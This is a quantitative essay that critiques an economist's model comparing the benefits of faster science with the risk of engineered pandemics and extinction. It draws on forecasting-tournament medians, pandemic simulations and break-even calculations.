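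The exit rates Clancy uses here, 0.05% and 0.46% a year, are far below the 2% he uses to discount the future. If he used 2% in both places, the experts' 10.25% by 2100 would become 49%, and the annual rate he derives for an onset in 2037 would rise from 0.53% to 0.92%, or to 0.71% if exits and pandemics are treated as competing risks.

A modeller can consistently use the forecaster's belief about leaving the regime to recover a pandemic rate, then combine that rate with their own view of how long the regime will last. A forecaster who gave 10.25% while believing there was a 30% chance of leaving the regime had a particular pandemic rate in mind for worlds that stay in it. Dividing by a much smaller chance of staying would attribute a higher rate to the forecaster than the one they had in mind.

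This justifies using two exit rates only if the lower ones match what the forecasters believed. Clancy's definition of a regime change is much broader than extinction or a year of 15% growth. If the experts also expected other kinds of upheaval to prevent pandemics, he has adjusted their forecasts too little. The combination also assumes that the pandemic rate does not depend on the pace of AI progress. Clancy himself expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build, and most of his 2% comes from AI. So someone who shares his expectations about AI may have reason to expect a higher pandemic rate than forecasters who thought rapid AI progress unlikely.

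### Solving for the onset

Clancy now assumes that the annual rate of engineered pandemics is q₀ until the onset year t₁, q₁ from then until 2050, and q₂ after 2050. The forecasts for 2030 determine q₀, which is 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.18% for experts. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 together determine q₂, which is 0.05% and 0.13%. The remaining rate, q₁, has to account for whatever part of the 2050 forecast q₀ leaves unexplained:

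(1 − q₀)^(t₁ − 2023) × (1 − q₁)^(2050 − t₁) = 1 − P₂₀₅₀.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so each onset year has its own q₁.

| Onset year t₁ | q₁, superforecasters | q₁, biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.064% | 0.41% |
| 2035 | 0.073% | 0.49% |
| 2037 | 0.079% | 0.53% |
| 2038 | 0.083% | 0.56% |
| 2040 | 0.092% | 0.64% |
| 2045 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 2049 | 0.60% | 4.7% |

With q₂ applied after 2050, every row reproduces all three conditional forecasts exactly. The forecasts do fix the total amount of extra risk before 2050, which is about 4.6 percentage points for experts and 0.57 for superforecasters. A later onset squeezes the same extra risk into fewer years. For experts, the size of the step is therefore approximately

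q₁ − q₀ = 4.6%/(2050 − t₁).

Since three forecasts cannot determine four unknowns, Clancy must choose the onset year. He wants to err towards overstating the danger, which favours a late onset and a high q₁. But his model assumes a constant rate once the perils begin, so he does not want q₁ to be far above q₂. He chooses the highest q₁ that is "not super sensitive" to the onset year and does not make the pandemic rate extremely volatile. He picks an onset of 2038 and a q₁ of 0.08% for superforecasters, and 2037 and 0.53% for experts. He notes that the rates stay within 25% of these values for any onset from 2030 to about 2040. The 15 years before the onset in his main model come from these two dates.

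The criterion does not single out 2037 or 2038, because the step's sensitivity to the onset year grows smoothly. Delaying the onset by a year increases the experts' step by 5% from 2030, by 8% from 2037 and by 25% from 2045. Where this sensitivity becomes excessive is a matter of judgment. It becomes extreme near 2050 only because 2050 was one of the dates in the question. The calculation also assumes that the onset is not before 2030, because it treats the average rate from 2023 to 2030 as q₀, the rate before the perils. If the danger began in 2027, q₀ would include some of it.

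The forecasters' arguments do not provide an onset year either. According to Williams, most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to synthesise or modify, letting more people create dangerous ones. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both lethal and contagious enough. Many also doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they could not aim. If more people gain this ability each year, the risk should rise gradually rather than in the single jump that Clancy assumes.

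He also gives two values of q₁ for the experts, 0.53% in the text and 0.58% in the summary table, and his later calculations use the higher one. With an onset in 2037, 0.58% implies a 9.6% chance of a pandemic by 2050 instead of the 9.06% he set out to match. The increase from q₀ becomes 0.40 percentage points instead of 0.35, so the error makes the added annual risk during the time of perils about one-seventh larger.

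### What happens after 2050

Clancy calculates q₂ but leaves it out of his main model, in which the higher rate lasts as long as the regime does. If the experts' q₁ of 0.53% began in 2037 and continued to 2100, the chance of an engineered pandemic by then would be about 30%, twice their conditional forecast of 14.6%. Clancy describes his scenario as "broadly consistent" with a range of the experts' estimates, but it is inconsistent with this one. The superforecasters' rate fits their forecast much better, giving a little over 5% compared with 4.2%.

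Choosing a different onset year would not solve the problem. A model with a single permanent rise in the rate would have only three unknowns, which three forecasts might be enough to determine, but it fits neither group's forecasts. The rate after the onset would have to equal the rate implied for 2050 to 2100. For experts this is 0.13%, which is lower than their rate before 2030, so there could be no rise at all. The superforecasters' rate after 2050, 0.054% before rounding, is above their starting rate, but even if it had begun in 2023, it would produce only a 1.46% chance of a pandemic by 2050, slightly below their forecast of 1.52%.

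Clancy argues that keeping the higher rate is conservative, since a longer period of danger leaves fewer people to enjoy the benefits of science. He adds that one can also see it as ignoring the forecasts for 2050 to 2100. Either reason is acceptable in a stress test of the case for science. But the result is more pessimistic than the experts were, so labelling it the expert view will lead readers to overestimate how much danger the experts expected.

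The rate may fall after 2050 because forecasters expect better vaccines and surveillance. Williams notes that participants gave all-things-considered estimates, which required them to guess which policies governments would adopt. Their estimates may therefore include defences that Clancy's model leaves out. Even if the rate is constant, uncertainty about its level would make the average rate fall over time. The medians don't show which of these explanations is right.

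### Did the forecasters expect a dangerous period?

Clancy calls the evidence weak. Most of the differences between intervals are much smaller than the standard deviation of the medians, and he accepts that the forecasters may not foresee a time of perils. Small changes to the superforecasters' medians would remove the pattern. Their rate would not have risen after 2030 if their median for 2030 had been 0.39% instead of 0.25%, and it would not have fallen after 2050 if their median for 2100 had been 4.6% instead of 4%.

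The rise and fall in the experts' annual rates is harder to remove. Their median forecast for 2030 would have to be 2.1% instead of 1.22% to eliminate the rise, and their median for 2100 would have to be 23% instead of 10.25% to eliminate the fall. But these medians come from at most 14 experts, who disagreed widely. At least two put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 above 25%, while the superforecasters' forecast of 4% would have ranked between the 14th and 21st percentiles of the expert group.

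There is a further problem with using medians. A median is a good summary of a group's answers to one question, but the median answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can come from different people. Calculating a rate from two of them treats them as one person's beliefs, which can produce a pattern that nobody expected. Here is an invented group of three:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual rates in the three intervals |
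|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5.5% | 7% | 0.73%, 0.03%, 0.03% |
| B | 0.5% | 4% | 20% | 0.07%, 0.18%, 0.36% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.014%, 0.015%, 0.016% |
| Median forecast | 0.5% | 4% | 7% | 0.07%, 0.18%, 0.06% |

Forecaster A thinks the danger is greatest now, while B and C think it will be greatest after 2050. The medians nevertheless peak between 2030 and 2050, because the medians for the first two periods are B's forecasts and the median for the third is A's. A time-of-perils model fitted to these medians would therefore have a clear onset and a clear end, although none of the three forecasters believes in both.

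The onset is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem than the end. If every participant expected a level or falling rate, nobody's probability for 2050 could be more than about 27/7 times their probability for 2030, since the two periods last 27 and 7 years. The same limit would then apply to the medians. Both groups' medians exceed it, so at least some people in each group expected the rate to rise after 2030, though they may have been a minority. The medians give no such guarantee for the fall after 2050, as the invented group shows. Calculating each participant's rates before taking medians would show how many people expected a rise followed by a fall.

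The most pessimistic experts seem to have expected the annual risk to be lowest from 2030 to 2050, when the median forecasts put it highest. Clancy uses charts of the individual answers to construct a path close to the experts' 90th percentile, with a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After he adjusts for leaving the regime, the annual rate is about 0.75% until 2030, 0.34% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.64% after that.

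Clancy concludes that these experts' forecasts fit better with a time of perils that has already begun, in which case pausing science now would be too late to delay it. That is a reasonable interpretation of 5% by 2030, but the later part of the path is less reliable. He estimated the three points separately, so they may not reflect the same people's views, and his adjustment exaggerates the final rise. Without the adjustment, the rates are 0.73%, 0.27% and 0.36%. With or without it, the median path starts at less than a quarter of the pessimists' rate, so its increase in 2037 doesn't capture a danger that some of the experts thought was already present.

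## From pandemic rates to excess mortality and extinction rates

The pandemic rates q₀ and q₁ give the annual chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. They don't distinguish a pandemic that kills just over 1% from one that kills 90%. Clancy's model uses the excess mortality rate *d* (the increase in one person's annual probability of death) and the extinction rate *d*ₓ, so he also has to estimate how deadly these pandemics would be. He does this using the tournament's forecasts for the two worst outcomes and a few assumptions of his own.

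### The forecasts for the worst outcomes

Participants gave these forecasts in the surveys before and after the tournament. The last column shows the final forecasts after Clancy adjusts them for the chance of leaving the epistemic regime.

| Outcome by 2100, engineered pathogens | Group | First survey | Last survey | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 1.3% | 0.85% | 0.88% |
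| Catastrophe | Biorisk experts | 3.9% | 4% | 5.70% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Extinction | Biorisk experts | 1% | 1% | 1.43% |

Williams reports slightly different medians for catastrophe in the last survey, 0.8% and 3%. Using them would lower *d* by less than a tenth for either group.

The superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about how likely an engineered catastrophe is to end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of about one in 85, and the experts' medians imply one in four.

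Older estimates do not settle the matter, because the four that Williams compares with the tournament's totals are for different events, and the highest is 330 times the lowest. The tournament's totals for all pathogens were 0.012% for superforecasters and 1.01% for experts. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from pathogens at 3.3% by 2120, and a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 2.05% for extinction by 2100. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave 0.17% for a population decline of more than 95% by 2100. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.01% for an "infinite impact" by 2115.

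### The annual extinction rate

Clancy assumes that nobody can engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction until the time of perils begins. The whole risk up to 2100 then falls in the years after the onset:

1 − P(extinction by 2100) = (1 − dₓ)^(2100 − t₁).

For experts, the onset in 2037 leaves 63 years until 2100. Their conditional chance of avoiding extinction is 98.57%, and subtracting the 63rd root of this from 1 gives an annual extinction rate of 0.02286%. For superforecasters, the onset in 2038 leaves 62 years, and the rate is 0.00016%. Clancy's printed formula uses an extinction forecast to 2050, but his results use the forecast for 2100. Using 2050 as the end date throughout would give a rate of 0.11% for experts, almost five times as high.

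The experts' extinction rate is about 140 times the superforecasters', although the original forecasts differ by a factor of 100. The adjustment for leaving the regime widens the gap because it raises the experts' forecast by 43% and the superforecasters' by 4%.

Clancy calls the assumption of zero risk before the onset conservative, meaning that it exaggerates the benefit of delaying the perils. If the same share of engineered pandemics caused extinction before and after the onset, the experts' extinction rate would rise from 0.0066% to 0.0214%, an increase of 0.0148 percentage points instead of 0.0229. The superforecasters' increase would fall by more than half. Forecasters gave a probability of extinction only for 2100, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which assumption is closer to what they believed.

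### The share of pandemics that become catastrophes

Dividing the extinction rate by q₁ gives the share of pandemics that kill everyone, which is 3.9% for experts and 0.2% for superforecasters. Among the remaining pandemics, Clancy calls the share that kill at least 10% of humanity *c*, and he assumes that it is the same before and after the onset. He chooses the value of *c* that reproduces the conditional forecast of catastrophe:

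1 − P(catastrophe by 2100) = (1 − c × q₀)^(t₁ − 2023) × (1 − c × q̂₁ − dₓ)^(2100 − t₁).

Here q̂₁ = q₁ − dₓ is the rate of pandemics that don't cause extinction. The first factor is the chance of no catastrophe in the years before the onset, and the second is the chance of neither a catastrophe nor extinction in the years after the onset.

The equation has no simple solution, so Clancy solves it numerically, but adding up the annual rates gives a close approximation. A 5.7% chance of catastrophe corresponds to annual rates that add up to 5.87%. Extinction accounts for 63 × 0.0229%, or 1.44%, which leaves 4.43% for other catastrophes. The annual rates of non-extinction pandemics add up to 14 × 0.18% + 63 × 0.557%, or 37.6%. Dividing 4.43 by 37.6 gives a *c* of 0.12. The value for superforecasters is 0.16.

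These values understate the difference between the two groups. Excluding extinction, the experts' unadjusted forecasts for 2100 are 3% for a catastrophe and 9.25% for a pandemic, so about 32% of their pandemics would be catastrophes. The same calculation gives 21% for superforecasters. The experts' *c* is much lower than 32% because Clancy extends their high pandemic rate to 2100, which produces about twice as many pandemics as they forecast. The number of catastrophes still has to match their forecast, so catastrophes become a smaller share of pandemics.

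This limits the error from an inflated q₁. The extra pandemics all fall in the mildest category, while the forecasts for 2100 still determine the combined risk of catastrophe and extinction. If Clancy had used his first value for the experts' q₁, 0.53%, instead of the 0.58% in his summary table, *c* would have been 0.13 and *d* about 0.037%, only 4% lower than his result.

### Adding up the deaths

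Clancy still needs an average death toll for each kind of pandemic. He assumes that those killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that those killing more than 10% but leaving survivors kill 20%. He ignores engineered outbreaks that kill less than 1%. Multiplying each annual probability by the share of humanity killed gives a person's annual risk of death. The calculation for the biorisk experts is as follows:

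| Share of humanity killed | Annual probability before onset | Annual probability after onset | Average share killed | Annual risk of death before | Annual risk of death after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 0.158% | 0.490% | 2% | 0.0032% | 0.0098% | 0.0066% |
| 10–99.9% | 0.0216% | 0.0669% | 20% | 0.0043% | 0.0134% | 0.0091% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.0229% | 100% | 0% | 0.0229% | 0.0229% |
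| Total | 0.18% | 0.58% | | 0.0075% | 0.0460% | 0.0385% |

The total in the last column, 0.0385%, is the experts' *d*. (The rows add up to slightly more because of rounding.) By the same calculation, the superforecasters' annual risk of death rises from 0.0020% to 0.0041%, so their *d* is 0.0021%. Clancy uses only the increases because he counts the risk before the onset as part of ordinary mortality.

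Extinction accounts for 59% of the experts' *d* but only 8% of the superforecasters'. Catastrophes that leave survivors account for about 61% of the superforecasters' *d*. If extinction were excluded, the experts' *d* would be about 8 times the superforecasters' instead of 18 times.

Most of the experts' *d* therefore depends on a single median from seven people, on a question that the teams never debated. If that median had been 0.5% instead of 1%, their *d* would be about 0.029%. The superforecasters' *d* also depends heavily on one median. With the 0.1% from their first survey, their extinction rate would be ten times as high and their *d* would be 0.0034%.

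Clancy suggests that *d* = 0 and the experts' *d* are roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles of the superforecasters' views. He bases this on forecasts of a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, where the experts' median of 10.25% is near the superforecasters' 90th percentile. But a superforecaster who gave 10% on that question may not have shared the experts' view of extinction. Combining the experts' pandemic forecasts with the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction gives a *d* roughly half that of the experts.

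### How much the severity assumptions matter

Clancy gives no source for the averages of 2% and 20%, which he describes as his preference. The limits of the two categories do restrict how wrong the averages can be, because pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity cannot kill less than 1% or more than 10% on average. Recalculating *d* with other averages gives:

| Average deaths in the two categories | *d*, biorisk experts | *d*, superforecasters |
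|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% (the minimum) | 0.031% | 0.0011% |
| 2% and 20% (Clancy) | 0.0385% | 0.0021% |
| Power law | 0.044% | 0.0029% |
| 2% and 40% | 0.048% | 0.0034% |
| 5.5% and 55% (the midpoints) | 0.066% | 0.0055% |
| 10% and 100% (the maximum) | 0.10% | 0.0099% |

A power law, often used to describe disasters whose sizes vary enormously, assumes that every tenfold increase in the death toll reduces the probability by the same factor. If that factor is *c*, the averages are 2.6% and 26% for experts and 2.8% and 28% for superforecasters. Clancy's round numbers are therefore reasonable but a little low, although he generally tries to overstate the danger.

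Even with the highest possible averages, the superforecasters' *d* is below the lowest possible value for experts. Better knowledge of how many people a typical engineered pandemic would kill could change either estimate considerably, but the two groups' estimates would still differ.

### Average risk and rare mass death

Clancy conveys the scale of *d* by comparing it with covid-19. *The Economist* estimated about 10 million excess deaths worldwide in 2021, which he rounds to 0.1% of the population. The superforecasters' *d* equals one additional pandemic year like 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' equals one every two and a half years. Without the rounding, the share is 0.126% and the intervals are about 60 years and 3.3 years. If the comparison instead used the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 together, the intervals would be about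 90 and 5 years.

Covid-sized pandemics every few years would match the average number of deaths, but the forecasts imply much rarer and deadlier pandemics. With eight billion people alive, the experts' *d* amounts to about 3.1 million additional deaths a year. In the scenario that Clancy builds from their forecasts, an engineered pandemic happens only about once in 170 years and kills 7.9% of humanity on average, or some 640 million people. There is a 69% chance that none happens between 2037 and 2100. In the superforecasters' scenario, one happens about every 1,250 years and kills 5.1% on average, and the chance of none before 2100 is 95%.

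If each year's risk is independent of the last, the expected number of survivors depends only on the average death rate. It is the same whether 0.0385% of people die every year or a few disasters kill far more at once, as long as the average is the same. Clancy's model adds up individual welfare, so it can use *d* without simulating separate pandemics.

The average becomes misleading when the harm is out of proportion to the deaths. Losing a fifth of humanity within five years could destroy governments and supply chains that would easily withstand the same number of deaths spread over centuries. Conversely, a first engineered pandemic might frighten governments into controls that prevent a second. The model leaves out both effects, but it does treat extinction, the most extreme case, separately. There, *d* covers the deaths and the descendants lost while the present regime lasts, and *d*ₓ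 covers the future beyond it. The calculation therefore uses the extinction forecast twice without double-counting any lives.

### Simulating the whole range of death tolls

Epidemiologists can avoid assumed averages by simulating pandemics of every size. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method from the insurance industry, which simulates floods and earthquakes because the historical record contains too few extreme events. Most of the researchers work at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They did the study for a chapter of *Disease Control Priorities*, the World Bank's reference work on global health, and the Center for Global Development released it as a working paper.

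The modelers set a range of plausible values for each feature of an outbreak, such as how easily the pathogen spreads, what share of patients it kills, and how soon governments respond and vaccines arrive. The program picked a value for each feature, started an outbreak somewhere in the world and followed it along travel routes until transmission stopped. Repeating this millions of times produced 100,000 simulated versions of the next year. The share of simulated years with at least a given number of deaths is the annual probability of a pandemic that severe.

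Respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from new coronaviruses. Ebola and similar fevers add only 26,000. In Clancy's units, 2.5 million deaths a year is an annual risk of 0.032% per person. Natural pandemics would thus already be nearly as dangerous as the experts expect the added engineered ones to be, and 15 times as dangerous as the superforecasters expect those to be.

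As in Clancy's table, rare disasters account for most of the average annual deaths. Half the simulated outbreaks kill only 120 people on average, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths. Pandemics that kill more than 100 million have an annual probability of 0.6% and contribute 1.12 million deaths to the annual average, so each kills about 190 million people on average, or 2.4% of the world's population. This supports Clancy's estimate that pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of the population kill 2% on average.

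The simulation provides no such support for his 20%. In its worst year in a thousand, pandemics kill 220 million people, or 2.8% of humanity. About one in eight of the simulated pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity exceeds 2.8%. With the experts' *c*, about one in eight exceeds 10%. Clancy's engineered pandemics therefore have a much more dangerous tail than natural ones. This is to be expected if people designed the pathogens to kill, but the size of the difference rests only on the forecasters' judgment.

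The simulation and the tournament also give very different estimates for natural pandemics, despite centuries of records. Madhav and colleagues put the annual probability of more than 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity, at 0.8%. For 2030 to 2050, the tournament's forecasts for natural pathogens imply an annual probability of 0.06% for superforecasters and 0.21% for experts. Many forecasters had lowered the historical rate to account for modern medicine, but the simulation also includes vaccination campaigns and public health measures. If superforecasters underestimated engineered pandemics by the same factor of 13, for which there is no direct evidence, their *d* would be close to 0.03%.

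The simulated tail is very uncertain. The published confidence intervals cover only sampling variation between sets of simulated years, not uncertainty about the model's inputs and structure. A massive pandemic might provoke a far stronger response than the model allows for, or cause society to collapse. The results also depend on the correction for unreported deaths. When Madhav and colleagues count only the deaths that authorities would report, a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which would kill between 87 and 433 million people today, has an annual probability below 0.001%. (They also give a ten-year probability below 1%, which suggests that they meant 0.1% per year.) Either annual figure is far below the 0.6% for pandemics that kill more than 100 million people when unreported deaths are included.

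These results cannot determine the risk from engineered pathogens. Madhav and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents, which they say would require separate modelling of terrorists' abilities and strategies and of safety practices in particular laboratories. Their inputs also come largely from past outbreaks. The simulated influenza viruses kill at most 29% of patients and the simulated relatives of SARS at most 24%. Relatives of MERS, a coronavirus that spreads mainly in the Middle East, kill 30% to 40%, but each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so these outbreaks die out. No virus in the respiratory simulation both spreads around the world and kills most of the people it infects, the combination that makes engineered pathogens frightening.

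A modeller could add such a pathogen by hand and use the program to estimate how many people it would kill. This estimate would improve on Clancy's assumed 20%, at least for that pathogen. The modeller would still need to know how often someone would succeed in making and releasing it, and there is no record of past events from which to simulate that rate.

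## How Clancy's conclusions depend on the estimates

Clancy compares the value of science with that of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000. The gift raises the logarithm of their income by 1/50,000, which adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare. He divides the welfare from a year of science by the $357 billion the world spends on basic research in a year, and compares the result with the welfare from the gift. A return of 100 means the average dollar spent on science does 100 times as much good as the gift. An error in the spending figure would change the size of the return but not whether it is positive.

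| Excess mortality rate, *d* | Return, simple model | Return, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters, 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biorisk experts, 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even value of *d* | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

The simple model assumes permanent population growth, while the other assumes a fixed number of births and medical gains that gradually slow. In both, the experts' forecasts reduce the return by about 30%, and the superforecasters' forecasts barely change it. The break-even *d* is three to four times the experts' value and more than sixty times the superforecasters'. To reach 0.1545% a year, engineered pandemics would have to kill half of humanity every 320 years, or 1% every six and a half years. Even if every pandemic were as deadly as its size category allows, the experts' *d* would be 0.10%, and science would still do more good than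 harm.

These figures leave out the loss of humanity's long-run future through extinction, which changes the picture completely.

### Why the two versions differ

The return is almost five times as high in the simple model, mostly because of how that model treats health. In the simple model, a year of medical progress permanently raises the population growth rate, so its effect compounds over generations. When health is modeled realistically, the pure health effect falls from 175 to 25 and its interaction with income falls from 88 to 5, while the income effect falls only from 68 to 39.

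The break-even *d* falls by just 15%, because the harm from the danger shrinks too. In the simple model, people saved by a delay have descendants, so the population stays larger from then on. If the number of births is fixed, the population is larger only until those people die.

Clancy uses the realistic version to estimate a return of 60 to 70. That version fits population projections better and makes the health gains roughly comparable to the income gains, as the economist William Nordhaus had found in earlier work. Clancy told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a return of 70 would not meet Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. His programme therefore aims to improve science rather than simply pay for more of it. In his hypothetical example, spending $1 billion a year makes science 10% more effective, which is equivalent to adding $36 billion of research, worth about $2.5 trillion.

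Clancy's error in the population growth rate after a pause understates the contribution of science to health. Correcting it changes the returns more than the conclusion. It raises the simple model's return without perils from 331 to about 405, the return under the experts' forecasts from 239 to about 305, and the break-even *d* to about 0.18%.

A more serious doubt is how much of the progress would have happened anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* warns that studies of the returns to research rarely establish what would have happened without the funding. Clancy's estimate that a pause would lose a quarter of a year's technological growth is partly a guess about this. If science contributed only half as much to both income and health as he assumes, the break-even *d* in the simple model would be about 0.08%. That is still twice the experts' *d*, but the return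 under their forecasts would fall from 239 to about 86.

### The exit rate can reverse the result

The returns are far more sensitive to the annual probability of leaving the epistemic regime. A 2% rate implies that the world changes beyond recognition every 50 years, which the host, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted in the 80,000 Hours interview. Clancy agreed that this would be too often for the past, but he expects the future to be stranger. He also prefers to be humble about long-range predictions, though he conceded that someone could then ask why he had not picked 5%.

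Recalculating the simple model with other rates shows how much depends on the choice:

| Annual exit rate | Return with no perils | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 13,000 | 0.42% |
| 2% | 331 | 0.15% |
| 3% | 54 | 0.064% |
| 4% | 14 | 0.029% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.014% |

If correct, Rodriguez's objection strengthens the case for science, although the return of 13,000 is not credible because it comes mainly from centuries of population growth. But Clancy's conclusion fails if the exit rate is above about 3.6%, because the experts' *d* then exceeds the break-even value and a pause would be better even without counting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey implied rates of up to about 3% for AI alone, depending on how large a change counts as ending the regime. The conclusion still holds at 3%, but with much less room for error than the original figures suggest.

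### Why the onset year hardly matters

If the perils began next year instead of in 15 years, and a pause could still delay them, the simple model's return would fall from 326 to 325 with the superforecasters' *d* and from 239 to 227 with the experts'. Clancy considers such an early start implausible and uses it as a worst case.

A pause removes one year of danger no matter when the danger begins. With an earlier onset, the people who die in that year lose more of their lives before the benefits of science arrive, and the present regime is more likely to still be in place. In the experts' case, this raises the loss before the benefits arrive from 33 to about 44, a large proportional increase, but the loss is still small compared with the benefits. The timing matters more when *d* is high, so an immediate onset lowers the break-even *d* from 0.1545% to 0.132%.

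This test holds *d* fixed, although in the forecasts a later onset implies a higher *d*. Repeating the whole conversion with the experts' forecasts gives a *d* of about 0.031% for an onset in 2030 and about 0.055% for 2045. Only an onset in 2049 brings it to about 0.13%, close to break-even. That case requires the pandemic rate to jump suddenly to 4.7% a year and stay there for the rest of the century, which contradicts the experts' forecast for 2100. Uncertainty about the onset year therefore only slightly weakens the result on mortality.

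### When the danger comes anyway

Pausing science helps only if new science brings the danger. A pause would achieve nothing if researchers have already published everything a bioterrorist needs and people lack only the skill to use it. AI could then supply that skill, and Clancy thinks basic science arguably does not limit AI progress at present. A pause would also achieve nothing if the time of perils has already begun.

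In these "too late" cases, the simple model's return is 330 with the superforecasters' *d* and 305 with the experts'. Both are higher than before because the model no longer attributes an extra year of danger to science. The return is still below 331, since some of the people who would have benefited from science die in pandemics first. But it is positive for any *d* below 100%, so there is no break-even value of *d*.

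The extinction risk also does not affect the decision, because pausing science would not reduce it. The case for acceleration can therefore be strong even in a very dangerous world, provided that the danger does not depend on further science.

### Adding extinction

The risk of extinction increases the loss from an extra year of danger by the annual extinction rate, *d*ₓ, times the value of the future beyond the present regime, *V\**, times the probability of ever reaching that future.

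Each year, humanity has a probability 1 − *p* of moving to the next regime. If it does not move, it has to survive the year's extinction risk to get another chance. Adding up the chances of moving in the first year, the second and so on gives the probability of ever reaching the next regime:

(1 − p)[1 + p(1 − dₓ) + p²(1 − dₓ)² + …] = (1 − p)/[1 − p(1 − dₓ)].

For the experts' extinction rate of 0.02286% a year, this is 98.9%. Clancy's derivation drops a factor of *p* from the cost, which makes the cost 2% too high. The factor is needed because extinction can prevent humanity from reaching the next regime only if humanity has not already reached it that year.

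Clancy finds the break-even value of *V\** by measuring it in years of present world welfare. Eight billion people with 2 units each enjoy 16 billion units a year. The simple model's return of 239 corresponds to 1.7 billion units, so a year of science is worth 0.107 years of present world welfare, or about 39 days. The extra danger reduces *V\** by 0.0226%, so the benefit equals the loss when *V\** is 0.107/0.000226, or 472 years. When health is modelled more realistically, a year of science is worth about eight days and the break-even is 95 years.

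| Forecasts | Model | Break-even value of the future, in years of present world welfare | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts | Simple | 472 | 0.45% |
| Biorisk experts | Realistic health | 95 | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | Simple | 90,964 | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters | Realistic health | 18,967 | 0.05% |

A pause is better if the future is worth more than the figure in the table. The simple model values all welfare within the present regime at about 94 years. With the experts' extinction rate and realistic health, the next regime therefore has to be worth only about as much as the present one for a pause to be better, which does not require an exotic view of humanity's prospects. With the superforecasters' extinction rate, it has to be worth about two hundred times as much.

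The break-even values are somewhat too low because the loss from extinction leaves out the chance that the regime ends before the danger begins. Correcting this and the missing *p* raises all four values by 38%. The experts' values become about 650 and 131 years, and the contrast between the two groups remains.

### What the future would have to be worth

To interpret these numbers, Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects about ten billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with this view should take the experts' estimate of extinction risk seriously but might disregard the superforecasters'. The answer also depends on wealth. If people were on average ten times as rich as today, a year of life would be worth 4.3 units instead of 2, and about 8,800 years of such a world would reach the superforecasters' lower break-even.

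A tiny chance of an enormous future can also change the conclusion. A one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity settles the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for a billion years, is worth as much in expectation as a million years of the world's present welfare. Anyone who accepts this calculation should prefer a pause even under the superforecasters' forecasts.

The last column of the table gives another way to judge the break-evens. It assumes a future with a constant population and income growth of 1% a year, and shows the annual discount rate at which that future would be worth exactly the break-even value. A lower rate makes the future worth more and favours a pause. (For the 95-year case, Clancy prints a discount factor of 0.99526, which would mean a rate of 0.47% and a future worth about 430 years. The 1.4% in his text is right, and the factor should be 0.9858.)

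He compares these rates with two that others have used. Tom Davidson used a discount rate of 0.2% in his 2022 report on the returns to research. That rate makes the future worth about 1,750 years, which is well above both of the experts' break-evens and far below both of the superforecasters'. The lowest rate in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis was 1.1%, which makes the future worth 132 years. Clancy concludes that reasonable valuations would favour a pause if the experts are right. At 1.1%, this holds only with realistic health, and the benefits and costs are practically equal after the correction for the delayed onset, so his conclusion is secure only at lower discount rates.

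### Clancy's verdict

Clancy nevertheless favours faster science. He gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right, especially about extinction. If the experts are right, he sees a 50% chance that the danger still depends on new discoveries, and then a 50% chance that faster science cannot reduce the danger by speeding up defences. Multiplying the 25% chance that the experts are right by these two probabilities gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

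He accepts that a large enough loss in that 6% could outweigh the gains in the other 94%. But he doesn't calculate an expected value, because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience and sees his own as closer to a thought experiment. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on the first. He would make exceptions for unusually risky fields, such as research that makes pathogens more dangerous. He cites climate policy as a precedent, since governments can encourage economic growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time.

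Clancy avoids this calculation, but it is easy to make. Suppose there is a 6.25% chance, his figure, that an extra year of science adds the extinction risk the experts forecast, and that otherwise it adds at most the risk the superforecasters forecast. With realistic health, science then breaks even if the future is worth about 2,000 years of present welfare, or nearly 3,000 after the correction for the delayed onset. In the simple model, without that correction, the future must be worth about 10,000 years. At Davidson's discount rate, it would be worth slightly less than the lowest of these figures. With a constant extinction risk of 0.01% a year and no growth in population or income, it would be worth 10,000 years. Many people who care about humanity's long-term survival would value it far more highly, so for them a 6% chance is not small enough to ignore.

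Clancy's 3 in 4 is also open to question, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions gave no reason to prefer either group's extinction forecasts. Even odds between the groups would double the chance to 12.5% and reduce the lowest break-even to about 1,000 years.

Faster science might also prevent extinction, which Clancy considers as likely as not, and an equally large gain would offset the possible loss. But a single extra year of science shifts the dangerous period without shortening it, so the gain requires either a lasting acceleration or defences that advance faster than the weapons.

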